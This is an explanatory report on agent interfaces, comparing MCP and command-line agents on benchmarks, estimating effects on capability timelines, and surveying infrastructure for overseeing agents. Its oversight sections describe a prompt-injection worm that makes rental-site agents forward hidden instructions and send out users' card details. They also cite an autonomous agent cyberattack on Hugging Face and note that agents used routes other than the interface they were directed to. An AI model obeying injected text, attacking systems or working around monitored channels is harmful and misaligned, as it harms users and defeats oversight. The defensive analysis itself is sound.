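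OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks, such as filling in a visa application. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 35.8%, GPT-5.5 at 49.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. Step limits and grading varied, so the size of the improvement is approximate. The scores also include credit for partly finished tasks. According to Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, Fable 5.1 fully completed only 41.7% of tasks in a run that used modified versions of them.

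Even so, 41.7% is about twice the best full-completion rate that Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported in July. Steelman Labs called relying on larger models and more text tokens a dead end, and argued that agents mostly work around the screen instead of learning to use it.

Final scores can hide mistakes along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Agents are also slow when they work through screens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is much faster, but 40 minutes is still a long time for work that a few API calls might do in seconds.

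### One GitHub task, seven scaffoldings

Practitioners' estimates of how much more MCP costs than the command line range from about 3 to 35 times, and Alier Forment and colleagues found none that they could reproduce. They therefore set one fixed task on a private GitHub project. The agent had to:

1. find a particular issue, which is a logged bug or request;
2. create a branch, a separate copy of the code to work on;
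3. apply a supplied change to a file;
4. save the change to the project's history;
5. open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change;
6. report how many files a certain folder contained.

The researchers checked the results in the project itself instead of trusting the agent's account. They used five models and seven scaffoldings, though not in every combination. Five of the scaffoldings support MCP, and these were tested with both MCP and the command line. The other two, pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and have only a command line.

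| Scaffolding | Runs completed | Input text tokens, command line | Input text tokens, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 | not supported |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 | not supported |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 83,954 | 70,836 |
| opencode | 7 of 8 | 137,800 | 130,382 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 410,797 | 235,892 |

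The text-token figures are medians for completed runs. They cover different mixes of models, so small differences mean little.

pi and Tau completed every run, which proves that an agent can do this task without MCP. In a later set of repeat runs they completed 11 of 12. On the command line, the other five scaffoldings used 5 to 28 times as many input text tokens. This gap doesn't measure the cost of MCP, because the researchers had not connected an MCP server in any of those runs. It comes from what else the scaffoldings do and send. Claude Code, for example, describes 27 built-in tools in each request, and its runs began at about 22,000 text tokens. Twenty such requests would use 440,000.

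The direct test of MCP was inconclusive. In 13 cases, the same scaffolding and model completed the task both with MCP and with the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input text tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of about 1.5, and nine of the 13 differences between MCP and the command line were small enough to be noise.

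The ratio of 29 came from a small model with 27 billion parameters running in Codex. With MCP, it made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million text tokens to finish the task. In Tau, the same model finished it with 17,416 text tokens.

Failed runs accounted for 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs, compared with 2.2% for the command line. But each interface had only three failures in 19 runs, and the failed runs cost just $0.41 and $0.06 in total. The MCP failures happened to occur with more expensive combinations of model and scaffolding. A single run can also change the percentage substantially. The MCP figure was above 40% until the researchers repeated one expensive run in which they had misconfigured a password.

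How the scaffolding delivers the tool list may matter more than the protocol. Four of the scaffoldings sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request. Hermes sent seven, including one for a tool that looks up the rest when needed, and its median MCP run used about a third as many text tokens as theirs. Hermes differs from the others in many ways, so this explanation is promising but not yet established.

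A single task can show that MCP is unnecessary for some work, but not how common such work is. GitHub is a favourable case for the command line because it has a mature program, `gh`, that models use well. Alier Forment and colleagues expect MCP to do better where no such program exists. Their experiment also cannot identify which feature of pi and Tau makes them cheap.

### Which interface the agents used

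In an earlier experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues connected agents to GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs but left other routes open. The agents used only the MCP tools in six runs, only the command line in six, both in six, and no tools in three. In four runs, they sent requests straight to GitHub's web API. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference.

Removing the credentials for the other route worked better. Among the main experiment's runs with a record of their tool calls, all 25 command-line runs used only the command line, while 11 of the 17 MCP runs used only MCP tools. Unless researchers check which tools agents used, they may therefore credit one interface with work done through another. Similarly, an overseer who watches only one interface may miss work done through another.

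### Three ways into workplace software

Bechard and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT support; GitLab, for software development; and ERPNext, for business records. The researchers work at ServiceNow. They compared agents that used existing MCP servers, agents that operated a web browser, and "terminal agents" that had a command line and a place to store files. They tested each type with four models, and also tested two of those models in a fourth set-up, with a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API.

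| Agent | Success rate, by model | Average cost per task, by model |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 33% to 39% | $0.11 to $0.58 |
| Web browser | 69% to 80% | $0.43 to $3.97 |
| Command line | 73% to 79% | $0.09 to $1.22 |
| One general API tool (two models) | 74% to 79% | $0.15 to $0.25 |

The MCP agents failed mostly because they lacked the right tools. ServiceNow's MCP server had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks were impossible with them. When asked to order an iPad Pro, one MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. The terminal agent first sent badly formatted requests to the wrong addresses, then worked out the right ones and placed the order.

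On the tasks that all three types of agent could attempt, the MCP agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the terminal agent. Many MCP tools let the agent fill in only some of the fields that the API accepts. MCP agents came closest to the others on ERPNext, whose server had just seven tools, but they were general ones that could read, create and update any kind of record.

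The single API tool closed nearly the whole gap. With Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 for the terminal agent. Bechard and colleagues conclude that most of the terminal agent's advantage came from flexible access to the API rather than the command line. They also stress that the problem was the particular tool lists rather than MCP itself, since an MCP server could also offer one general tool.

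These tasks were fairly simple, and most needed only a handful of API calls. The command line should be more useful for bulk work, where one short script can update dozens of records. But some actions don't work from the command line. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The API accepted the terminal agents' requests to do this, but nothing happened because the feature depends on browser cookies, so the agents failed all ten such tasks with every model.

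### Tools written by people and by models

The quality of a tool depends partly on who wrote it. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on two sets of web tasks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, using three agent frameworks. One framework combined browsing with the human-written APIs from the 2024 WebArena experiment. The other two, WALT and SkillWeaver, gave agents tools that language models had written by recording useful sequences of clicks.

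The human-written APIs helped every model on both benchmarks, adding 12 to 20 points on WebArena. Model-written tools reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Tools written by GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5-nano's WebArena score from 24.4% to 28.6% but lowered GPT-5's from 52.9% to 50.9%. SkillWeaver's agents left many of their tools unused, and those tools tended to be too specialised.

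Tools generally increased text token use in all three frameworks. The increase was largest with the human-written APIs, which averaged 437 per website. Only WALT, with about eight tools per site, needed fewer steps.

Lou and colleagues' results support both sides. Good APIs raised even GPT-5's score from 36.5% to 49.9%, but the same model scored 52.9% in WALT with no tools, apparently because WALT was better at browsing. As in the GitHub experiment, the scaffolding mattered at least as much as the interface.

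### The same actions in two formats

MCP and the command line usually let an agent take different actions, and they also present those actions differently. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same actions, either as MCP-style tools or as typed commands, in a simulated household, a simulated shop and a set of science exercises.

The format affected scores, but neither typed commands nor MCP was consistently better. Typed commands scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP in the household environment, but 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with MCP in the shop. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the two formats' scores never differed by more than four points. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired attempts, the two runs took different actions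 or got different results at some point, though some of this is presumably ordinary run-to-run variation.

This is weak evidence against the argument from training, because the researchers made up the commands for these simulated worlds and the models couldn't draw on years of examples as they can with `git`. But it suggests that the command line has no general advantage once familiarity and extra abilities are taken away.

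### Tools that agents ignore

Building tools for an agent doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Jia and colleagues added tools to OSWorld and reported a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest of the models they tested. This rate is the share of tasks that the model completed while also making the right choice about tools, which meant using one where it would help and avoiding them elsewhere. Later papers wrongly cite it as the share of tasks on which the model used a tool. Claude 4 Sonnet completed only 43.3% of the tasks and chose correctly in about 84% of those, so the low rate mostly reflects failed tasks.

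Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured tool use directly in *Screenshots or Tools?*, though only in small models. A reasoning model with eight billion parameters called a tool on 23.9% of the tasks where one was available. The tools raised its success rate by 4 percentage points but lowered a similar non-reasoning model's rate by 5.9. The researchers then trained the reasoning model to call spreadsheet tools about ten times as often, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't improve.

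Even the effect of tools on a single model is uncertain. Jia and colleagues found that tools raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate from 40.1% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues, using the feasible tasks from the same benchmark, found that tools lowered it from 47.7% to 43.5%. The results differ mainly in how well the model did without tools, probably because the teams used different scaffoldings and tasks. Hu and colleagues also found that tools lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate much more, from 61.9% to 48.4%.

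### Command-line programs usually call an API

Supporters of machine interfaces can reasonably respond to the command-line results by pointing out that command-line programs usually work with online services through the services' APIs, as `gh` does with GitHub. In Bechard and colleagues' ServiceNow runs with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to call ServiceNow's API. Without that API, the agent could have done very little.

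Most of these experiments therefore compare ways of presenting a machine interface, such as a long list of narrow tools, one general tool or a familiar command. They don't show that agents can do without one. Bechard and colleagues' results allow a better test, because they compare terminal agents using the API with browser agents using the screen. The browser agents succeeded about as often as the terminal agents with three of the four models, but cost two to eight times as much. As in the earlier experiment with simulated shops, the machine interface reduced costs more than it improved success rates.

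Sceptics can fairly answer that GitHub and ServiceNow built their APIs for programmers, not agents. If agents can use these existing APIs, a service with a good API may not need to build anything new.

### What both sides can accept

The two sides are closer than they appear. If a service has a complete, well-documented API, a strong model can use it without an MCP server. Without such an API, the agent has to use the screen, which works increasingly well but is still slow and expensive. Bechard and colleagues, who argue for the command line, also advise software companies to make every on-screen user action available through the API.

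Both sides can also agree that a good set of tools covers the whole service with a few flexible operations and gives the model detailed descriptions only when it needs them. MCP allows both. A standard tool list is most useful when the services an agent will use aren't known in advance, while an agent built for one repeated job can do without it.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about consumer services. GitHub has an API, but many shops and airlines offer the public only a website, and none of these experiments tested agents on a live one.

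## How far interfaces could shift capability timelines

If interfaces make agents cheaper and somewhat more reliable, they should bring forward the date when agents can do a given job. That date can mean three different things, which are easiest to see with flight booking:

- The ideal-tools date is when a model can book flights with complete, well-documented tools and nothing in its way.
- The real-world date is when an agent can book flights through airlines' services as they exist, with their missing functions, login checks and blocks on bots.
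- The adoption date is when agents make some chosen share of bookings, such as a tenth.

The best-known timeline mostly tracks when models could do tasks if they had ideal tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model should complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR's staff choose a suitable scaffolding for each model and fix spurious failures before the main test. The results don't include failures such as an airline blocking the model.

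Agent-facing interfaces mainly affect the other two dates:

| Interface | Ideal-tools date | Real-world date | Adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool protocols, such as MCP | No direct effect, but a possible one through training | Earlier where a service had no usable API | Earlier, because connecting a service takes less work |
| Tools offered by web pages, such as WebMCP | No direct effect | Earlier on sites that offer them | Earlier, because each task costs less |
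| Mandates and payment tokens | None | Earlier for purchases made while the user is away | Earlier if shops and banks accept them |
| Signatures and site rules | None | Earlier if they get agents admitted, later if sites use them to refuse agents | Earlier or later, for the same reason |

### What a one-off gain is worth

Suppose an interface lets agents complete tasks *k* times as long as before, while better models double that length every *d* months anyway. Without the interface, agents would need log₂(*k*) more doublings to manage the longer tasks. The interface therefore brings the date forward by *d* × log₂(*k*) months. The values below are illustrations:

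| Doubling time | Tasks 1.25 times as long | Tasks twice as long | Tasks eight times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 2.3 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 3.9 months | 12 months | 36 months |

The four-month row is closest to recent estimates. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before that update and reports that exponential growth has continued. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale and puts the doubling time at about five months, although its published conversion formula gives a figure closer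 to four.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by almost five months, which is more than the four months gained from an interface that doubles the horizon.

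None of the interface experiments measured *k*, but their success rates allow a rough estimate. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and

*k* = log(success rate without the interface) ÷ log(success rate with it).

In the simulated shops, NLWeb raised completion from 57% to 64%. That gives a *k* of 1.26, or a gain of about six weeks at a four-month doubling time. In nekuda's test, WebMCP succeeded 97% of the time and the best alternative 94%, which gives a *k* of about 2 and a gain of four months. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in success rates. If the alternative had scored 95%, the gain would have been three months. In the workplace tests, agents using a browser succeeded about as often as agents calling the API, so the gain was close to zero.

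For jobs that agents can already attempt through a screen, a good interface seems to bring capability forward by between zero and a few months. This gain may also be temporary. If later models operate screens as well as they call APIs, *k* falls towards 1, and the interface no longer brings forward the harder tasks those models make possible.

The formula doesn't apply when an agent has no access. If an airline blocks every agent, a model with twice the time horizon is blocked too. The date when agents can do the task in practice then depends on when the airline lets them in, and an interface could bring that date forward by years or not at all.

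### Slower progress outside benchmarks

A one-off gain is worth more months of progress when models improve slowly, and some evidence suggests that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If real-world horizons doubled only once a year, an interface that doubled them would be worth a year of model progress.

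Better interfaces would not close the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, but agents inside a software company presumably already have direct access to its code. According to METR, real work is also harder because it depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, involves other people, and often produces results that software can't grade. A better tool list helps with little of this. Naam's comparison is also open to dispute, since the benchmark index may be a poor measure and Anthropic, whose comparable figures are not public, may be well ahead of both companies.

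### Whether interfaces could make progress faster

A one-off gain brings every later date forward by the same amount, but a faster rate of progress brings distant dates forward more than near ones. If models improved 10% faster, each four-month doubling of task length would take about 11 days less. After 11 doublings, which multiply task length by about 2,000, those savings would match the four months gained from a one-off doubling, and they would keep growing after that.

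The most developed proposal for changing the rate is to use tool servers for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Each kind of task normally needs its own software to connect the model to a practice environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that MCP can replace much of this software, because a server's tool list already defines the actions the model can take.

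In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Salesforce and used it to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in three areas. Between areas, they changed only the task description, which specifies the servers, the instruction and the grading method.

| Area | Tools offered through MCP | Success at the start | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | One command line | 11% | 43% |
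| Answering hard questions from the web | Search and page reading | 22% | 52% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated applications | Each application's own tools | 48% | 55% |

The model also learned to work longer before answering. On web research, its average response grew from under 3,000 text tokens to around 40,000.

Luo and colleagues showed that one MCP-based system can train a model on quite different jobs, but they trained no comparison model without MCP, so their results don't show that it made the training more effective. They also measured the success rates on the training tasks, so the model may have improved less on new ones.

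An airline's live booking server would be a poor place to train an agent. Luo and colleagues run hundreds of attempts at once, and on a live server those attempts could make hundreds of real bookings. They also give each attempt its own copy of the environment, so that one attempt's changes don't affect another's grade. To do the same, a developer would have to build a copy of the airline's system that resets after each attempt, and MCP doesn't supply one. Servers that only search or read are easier to train on, and Luo and colleagues connected their web-research agent to live search.

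The difficulty of grading results is another limit. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. MCP standardises the agent's actions, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result.

There is little evidence that MCP has already changed the rate of capability growth. The research group Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. It also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. MCP came out that November, so it can't have caused either change. Cheaper training environments could still help sustain the faster rate.

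Records of agents' work could provide another kind of training data. Developers already train models on examples of tool use, and Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 project, MCP-Flow, that does this with MCP tools. A shared format would make records from many services easier to combine. But a log may record that a booking went through and not whether the traveller was happy with it, and a company would need permission to train on its customers' purchases. Companies that run both the model and the client software can keep such records under any protocol, so MCP may add less new data than its popularity suggests.

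Progress could also compound if agents built interfaces that helped other agents build better ones. Part of this already works, since Wu and colleagues' software generates commands for desktop programs, and those commands modestly raised success. But for progress to compound, the tools would have to help models at least as capable as the one that wrote them. In the web experiments by Lou and colleagues, model-written tools reliably helped only weaker models. *Mimosa Framework*, by Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes a related system in which agents find scientific tools through MCP, arrange them into a workflow and revise it after feedback. The system solved 43.1% of the tasks on a science benchmark with one model, but the benefit varied between models. The agents were also combining available tools, which is easier than building a new interface to a service.

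### Other causes of faster progress

Most estimates of what drives AI progress give agent-facing interfaces no separate role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per unit of training computation, improves about sixfold a year. They caution that extrapolating a trend ignores its causes.

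The recent faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is especially hard to attribute to interfaces. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, measured on a sample of the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. As Kaplan points out, this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It doesn't involve calling tools either, so interfaces could have contributed only indirectly, for instance by helping researchers work faster.

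AI's help with research probably affects capability timelines much more than interfaces do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

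Tools matter to AI-assisted research, but a laboratory can build them for its own code and computers without waiting for airlines to publish MCP servers or banks to accept mandates. If this research is now the main accelerator, public interfaces will affect where people can use capable models more than how soon those models arrive.

### Why adoption may still be slow

Good tools don't guarantee quick adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change how they work. One of their precedents is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David examined in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large gains in American factory productivity came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced a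 steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

An MCP server added to an otherwise unchanged travel agency could be like that first motor. Even with agents connected to its booking system, the agency still has to decide which bookings an agent may make alone, who pays when the agent picks the wrong date, and what the staff should do instead of making those bookings.

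The counterargument is that software is much easier to change than a factory. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten agent products to 100 services could take 1,000 separate connectors. With one, each product and service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. Agents can write much of that code. A new company can also design its work around agents from the start, with no old routines to replace.

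So far, these interfaces are being built faster than they are being used. Downloads of MCP's developer kits have soared, but merchants have been slow to prepare for payment tokens, and most llms.txt files go unread. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption lags behind invention, but it may be too early to judge. Most of these interfaces are less than two years old, and the factories David studied took decades to reorganize around electric power.

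A shopping platform could test the two explanations by switching on an agent interface for a randomly chosen half of its shops. Each month, it would count the orders agents completed at every shop, excluding those that customers returned or staff had to correct. If the cost of connecting is the main obstacle, orders should soon rise at the shops with the interface. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, both groups should have similar numbers of orders until owners change how they approve orders, handle returns and serve customers. The platform would also have to count agents' visits, because a lack of orders might only mean that few shoppers use agents.

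## The case for overseeing agents at their interfaces

The other claim about agent-facing interfaces is that they are good places to control what agents do. Alan Chan, in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to AI safety researchers, gives a short version of the argument:

1. Agents may misbehave despite their training. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations the developer didn't foresee, and competition may push companies to release agents too early.
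2. To do harm, an agent has to act on something outside itself. A scamming agent must reach a victim and get money moved.
3. The people and services it deals with can set conditions, or refuse to deal with it.
4. Conditions at the interface therefore limit the harm an agent can do, whatever its motives.

There is already evidence for the first premise. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

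The second premise has few exceptions. One is that an agent can harm its own user with bad advice, as a chatbot can. An agent working inside its developer's own systems still acts on something outside itself, but only the developer can set conditions there.

The third premise is weaker. An agent that breaks into a system, as in the Hugging Face attack, ignores the owner's conditions. A service also can't apply special rules to agents it mistakes for people. And a service may have little reason to refuse an agent if the service profits from the transaction and somebody else suffers the harm.

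A narrower version of the conclusion is still true. If a bank enforces a $120 limit, the limit holds whether the agent overspends by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or deliberately. But the agent's abilities still matter, because a more capable agent is better at finding a way to pay that has no limit. The limit also doesn't stop harmful purchases under $120.

Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. They sort this infrastructure by three functions. Attribution establishes which agent did something and who is responsible for it. Interaction covers how agents deal with services, people and each other. Response means detecting harm and remedying it.

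### Finding out who is responsible

Identity binding means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate, which doesn't display the driver's name. An agent's identifier needn't display a name either, provided that a trusted intermediary can reveal it when there is good reason. Identity binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

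Some forms of identity binding already exist. Banks verify their customers, and an OAuth login ties an agent's requests to an account. But the account may belong to a pseudonym, and when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, no comparable system covered dealings between two agents. They concede that identity binding means collecting personal data, which can leak, and that linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible.

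Part of the groundwork came from research on authenticated delegation, which means giving an agent authority in a way that others can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a service could verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. The user issues a signed credential containing the agent's identity, its permissions and some information about the user.

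The credential can also describe what the agent can't do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a physician's agent logs in to a patient-records system with ordinary login details. The agent can read only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent had instead presented a credential describing this limitation, the system could have requested a human review.

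Delegation is harder to verify when one agent passes work to a second, which passes part of it to a third. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, finds no production-ready way for every service along such a chain to trace the authorisation back to a person. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity systems would work at scale.

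### IDs and certificates

An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, such as a single chat session. The signed web requests described earlier identify only the operator (the company running the agent). The difference matters because two instances of the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number, which links to the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID could link to its past incidents, its certificates, or the agent that created it. If an agent divided a harmful task among a hundred sub-agents, an investigator could use their IDs to trace them back to that agent.

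The ID has to withstand three kinds of attack:

- **Tampering.** An attacker changes the ID on its way to the recipient. Ordinary web encryption prevents this.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker forges an ID and claims that it came from a trusted issuer. The issuer's digital signature exposes the forgery.
- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends.

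Even then, the information in the ID is only as reliable as its issuer.

IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and it is unclear how to make agents carry them. The 2024 paper recommended limited experiments, in which a payment service might serve agents without IDs but limit their rate of requests. In his talk, Chan suggested that a website could use anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid ID, though he called enforcement an open question. Such blocking would be hard for a site that also serves ordinary programs, which don't have IDs. Attackers could also steal IDs, or use them to single out valuable targets.

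Hadfield and colleagues describe a newer design from a workshop in August 2026. An agent registers with an independent registry, which records the responsible person or company and issues an identifier that doesn't reveal their name. The other party to a transaction can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as what the agent is authorised to do. A shop might skip the check for a $5 sale, while a bank might demand full details before opening an account. The system would have to handle agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds. Because checking is voluntary, it would work best where the party that checks stands to lose money.

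An ID can also include certificates, which are checkable claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential data after use. If customers prefer certified agents, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify. But Chan and colleagues concede that some claims may be impossible to verify, especially general guarantees of good behaviour, so a certificate could create false confidence. Certificates can also become outdated, and certifiers can be incompetent. Sometimes it is easier to check the agent's work than the agent. For example, a customer who can test a program doesn't need a certificate for the agent that wrote it.

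### A separate entrance for agents

An agent channel is a separate route into a service for agent traffic. It can be a software interface, such as an MCP server, or dedicated network equipment and addresses. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin objects that separating agents' traffic would probably require large-scale re-engineering of communications networks. That is a reasonable objection to dedicated networks, but a company can open an MCP server without rebuilding a network.

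An agent channel is especially useful in an emergency. Suppose many guests and hosts on a holiday-rental site let their agents handle their messages to each other. An attacker sends one agent a message with hidden instructions to forward it to every contact and send the user's saved card details to an outside address. The agent obeys, as do the agents that receive the forwarded message, and it spreads like a computer worm. Chan and colleagues cite 2024 research on such worms, in both text and images.

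If agents and people share one entrance, the site must either let the worm spread or shut everybody out. With a separate channel for agents, it can shut them out while people continue to read messages and make bookings in their browsers. Because this is less disruptive than a full shutdown, the site can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

Closing the channel doesn't repair infected agents or stop them from spreading the worm through other services. It also doesn't affect agents that use the site's ordinary pages. Chan and colleagues concede that a channel would achieve less if few agents used it. They are less worried about people or ordinary programs using the agent channel, since they would have to follow the same rules as agents.

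A service can attract agents to the channel by making it simpler than its web pages and allowing more requests. In 2025, Chan and colleagues argued that this might be urgent. Agents still struggled with pages made for people, so their operators had a reason to want an alternative, but that could soon change.

It has since become much weaker because the strongest agents now handle screens well. Working through a screen still costs more, which should lead most honest operators to use the channel, but an attacker might be willing to pay more to avoid inspection.

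Moving early is also risky, because a poor design is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. The protocol doesn't verify these announcements, which is how a Pakistani internet provider accidentally took YouTube down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it within the country. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

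### Stepping in, reporting and undoing

Agent channels and IDs need many participants, but an oversight layer can help even a single user or company. It combines a monitor that flags actions needing attention with a way for the user, a manager or another automated system to reject or correct them. On the rental site, an oversight layer could stop an agent from sending card details to an unfamiliar address, much as banks hold suspicious payments. It could also ask for help when an agent gets stuck, and record who approved what.

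Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to ignore frequent warnings and to trust automated systems too much. An AI monitor may be more attentive, but better monitors cost more to run. Companies may also offer too few controls, because a firm that earns money from agents' transactions has little reason to help users block them.

Incident reporting addresses harm that an agent's operator can't see. The operator of the first infected agent wouldn't know what its messages did to other people's agents. Chan and colleagues propose systems through which people, and agents themselves, could report such incidents. These reports would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company is monitoring them.

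Reports about anonymous agents may contain little useful information for investigators, and attackers could send many false reports to distract from real ones. Companies may also stay silent for fear of harming their reputations. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to reduce that fear.

A rollback voids or reverses an agent's action, as a bank does with a fraudulent payment. The rental site could delete the worm's messages, which would protect agents that hadn't read them yet, but it couldn't retrieve card details that had already reached the attacker. Chan and colleagues concede that some harm, such as a physical injury, can't be undone.

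Merchants may also resist rollbacks, because they can't plan around orders that might be cancelled. And if reversing mistakes is free, users and developers have less reason to prevent them. One answer is to offer rollbacks as insurance, with a premium and a deductible.

### Four controls against the worm

The four jobs of oversight introduced at the beginning (authentication, logging, rate limits and audit) would affect the worm in different ways.

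**Authentication** keeps out strangers and impostors. It wouldn't stop the worm, because the infected agents belong to genuine customers and have valid access tokens, but it would let the site cut off one operator's agents if only they were infected. Limiting the permissions attached to each token could do more, since an agent that may read listings but not send messages can't pass the worm on through the site, whatever instructions it reads.

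**Logging** prevents harm only if somebody acts on the record. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes activity logs, which help investigators afterwards, from real-time monitoring, which lets an operator or a service intervene. It also explains why the location of a log matters. The rental site can record which agent messaged which, but not whether an agent sends card details somewhere else. The agent's operator normally has access to everything the agent reads and sends, so an investigator would need records from both. Chan's summary of the paper adds that monitoring works best when an action clearly breaks a rule. Forwarding one message to every contact within seconds probably would, but an unusual booking might not.

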